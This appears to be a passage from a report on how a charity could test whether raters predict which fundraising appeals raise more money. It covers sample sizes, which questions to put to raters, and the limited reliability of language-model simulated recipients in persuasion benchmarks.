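Few charities could test every new draft on thousands of people, but they could use a smaller sample to find out how far to trust their raters. O'Keefe's work on message ratings showed that this requires comparing ratings with outcomes across messages, not across people.

The number of messages then matters more than how precisely the charity measures each one. Suppose about 10% of people donate on average, the messages' true donation rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and ratings have a true correlation of 0.5 with those rates. Testing 37 messages on 3,800 people each would require about 140,000 recipients and give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Testing 100 messages on 400 people each would give the same chance with 40,000. The charity would measure each donation rate much less precisely, but the errors would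 partly cancel out across the larger set of messages.

A charity that can test drafts on only 4,000 people has two options. It could send one draft to 2,000 of them and a second draft to the rest, which would detect a gap of about 2.7 points or more between those two drafts. Or it could take the 20 drafts that raters liked most and the 20 they liked least, and send each to a different 100 people. That would detect an average gap of about 2.8 points or more between the two sets, and the result would also help the charity decide whether to trust its raters on the next draft. Finding no gap would be less informative, because modestly useful ratings could easily produce a difference smaller than 2.8 points.

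A sample this small can do little to separate tone from substance. If the charity mainly suspects that its raters reward warmth, it should use the sample on pairs where the warmer draft makes the weaker offer.

### What to ask the raters

In most studies that ask for a single preference, researchers can't tell whether the rater was judging tone or predicting success. The charity should ask raters which message in each pair sounds warmer, which they prefer, and which they expect to raise more money.

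The remedy depends on which appeal raters expect to raise more money. If they expect the plain and strong appeal to raise more but still prefer the warm and weak one, they are knowingly choosing tone, and instructing them to choose the more effective message may be enough. If they expect the warm and weak appeal to raise more, that instruction won't help, because they already believe they are choosing the more effective message.

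Raters can judge different qualities separately to some extent. In the study by He and colleagues, raters favoured the new method on logic but not on fluency, even though the same people answered both questions about the same messages. But an overall impression can also affect specific answers. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Giving each of the three questions to a different group would be safer, although it would triple the number of raters.

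The charity could also test whether raters lack information by giving half of them a fact sheet with the usual donation rate, a description of the people on the mailing list and the results of earlier appeals that offered to double gifts. The sheet would leave out the results of the messages under test. If raters with the sheet choose the more successful message more often than raters without it, missing information was part of the problem. In a negotiation, the sheet would give the principal's limit, the best alternative and recent prices for similar goods. Another group could rate the messages after learning the results, since delayed ratings worked well in the simulated shop.

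The staff's answers will show whether knowing the charity and its donors helps. Campaign professionals predicted the effects of political messages no better than the public did, so the charity shouldn't assume its staff will do better than outsiders.

### Simulated recipients

A language model can simulate thousands of recipients in an afternoon, which would remove the sample-size problem if it responded as people do. So far, results with simulated recipients depend heavily on the simulator.

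*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) introduces 1,000 simulated people with detailed reasons for their views. For example, two people might both find camping exhausting, one because a tent once leaked and the other because she did all the shopping, driving and cooking. Offering a better tent would address only the first person's objection. The table compares success rates on this benchmark and an older one, CToMPersu, whose characters have beliefs and desires but no such history. DeepSeek wrote the persuader's messages in every case, using the simplest method.

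| Model playing recipient and judge | Success, older benchmark | Success, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 80.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 72.1% | 4.9% |

Part of the drop comes from the new benchmark's stricter rules, which count a success only when the recipient explicitly accepts with no unmet condition. But even under those rules, changing the recipient and judge moved the success rate from 4.9% to 25.2%. A success rate from a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how many people a message would persuade.

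Rankings of persuaders may be more stable. Zhuang and colleagues compared three persuasion methods on the new benchmark, and their order was the same with all three recipient models. But one of the methods was adapted from the MA²P planning procedure, which the same three researchers had helped develop. In the original paper, MA²P raised DeepSeek-v3's success on CToMPersu from 53% to 80%. In the new tests on CToMPersu, the adapted version changed DeepSeek's success by only about a percentage point, whichever model played the recipient. The two papers used different recipients and conversation lengths, so this isn't an exact replication, but the original gain evidently depended on the setup.

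Three computer-science graduate students also rated 400 conversations from the two benchmarks and found that the new characters had reasons that were easier to identify and that shaped the characters' replies more. These ratings support the claim that the characters are better written, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test whether real people with similar histories would respond to the same arguments.

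Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, collected human data from 255 conversations in which people reported their beliefs. They also ran tests with simulated recipients in which they replaced GPT-5's arguments with a single repeated sentence stating that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the beliefs of two ordinary simulators moved 0.076 and 0.098 further after the bare sentence than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case about internet censorship, a simulated recipient's belief moved by 0.003 after GPT-5's arguments and by 0.89 after the bare sentence.

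These simulators also produced implausible rankings. Against five leading AI models, the bare sentence came second with one simulator and first with the other. It came last with a third simulator that Moore and colleagues built, which stores a recipient's related beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them after each message. It is reasonable to assume that the bare sentence would fail with people, but they didn't test this. The third simulator was also barely better than the others at predicting how individuals' beliefs would change (its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for each of the other two). Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional.

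Simulated recipients may also agree without being persuaded. In a later set of simulations by He and colleagues, recipients who didn't know the theory accepted as often as those who did, although their stated beliefs moved by only about 0.04. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would significantly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants showed no significant change compared with the non-personalised versions.

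The charity could still use simulated recipients to find confusing sentences and test its procedures before writing to anyone. It could also have the simulated recipients choose between the same pairs of appeals as the human raters, and count how often they pick the one that raised more money. If they do well, the charity could use them to screen similar appeals, and occasionally test some on real donors to check that their choices still predict donations.
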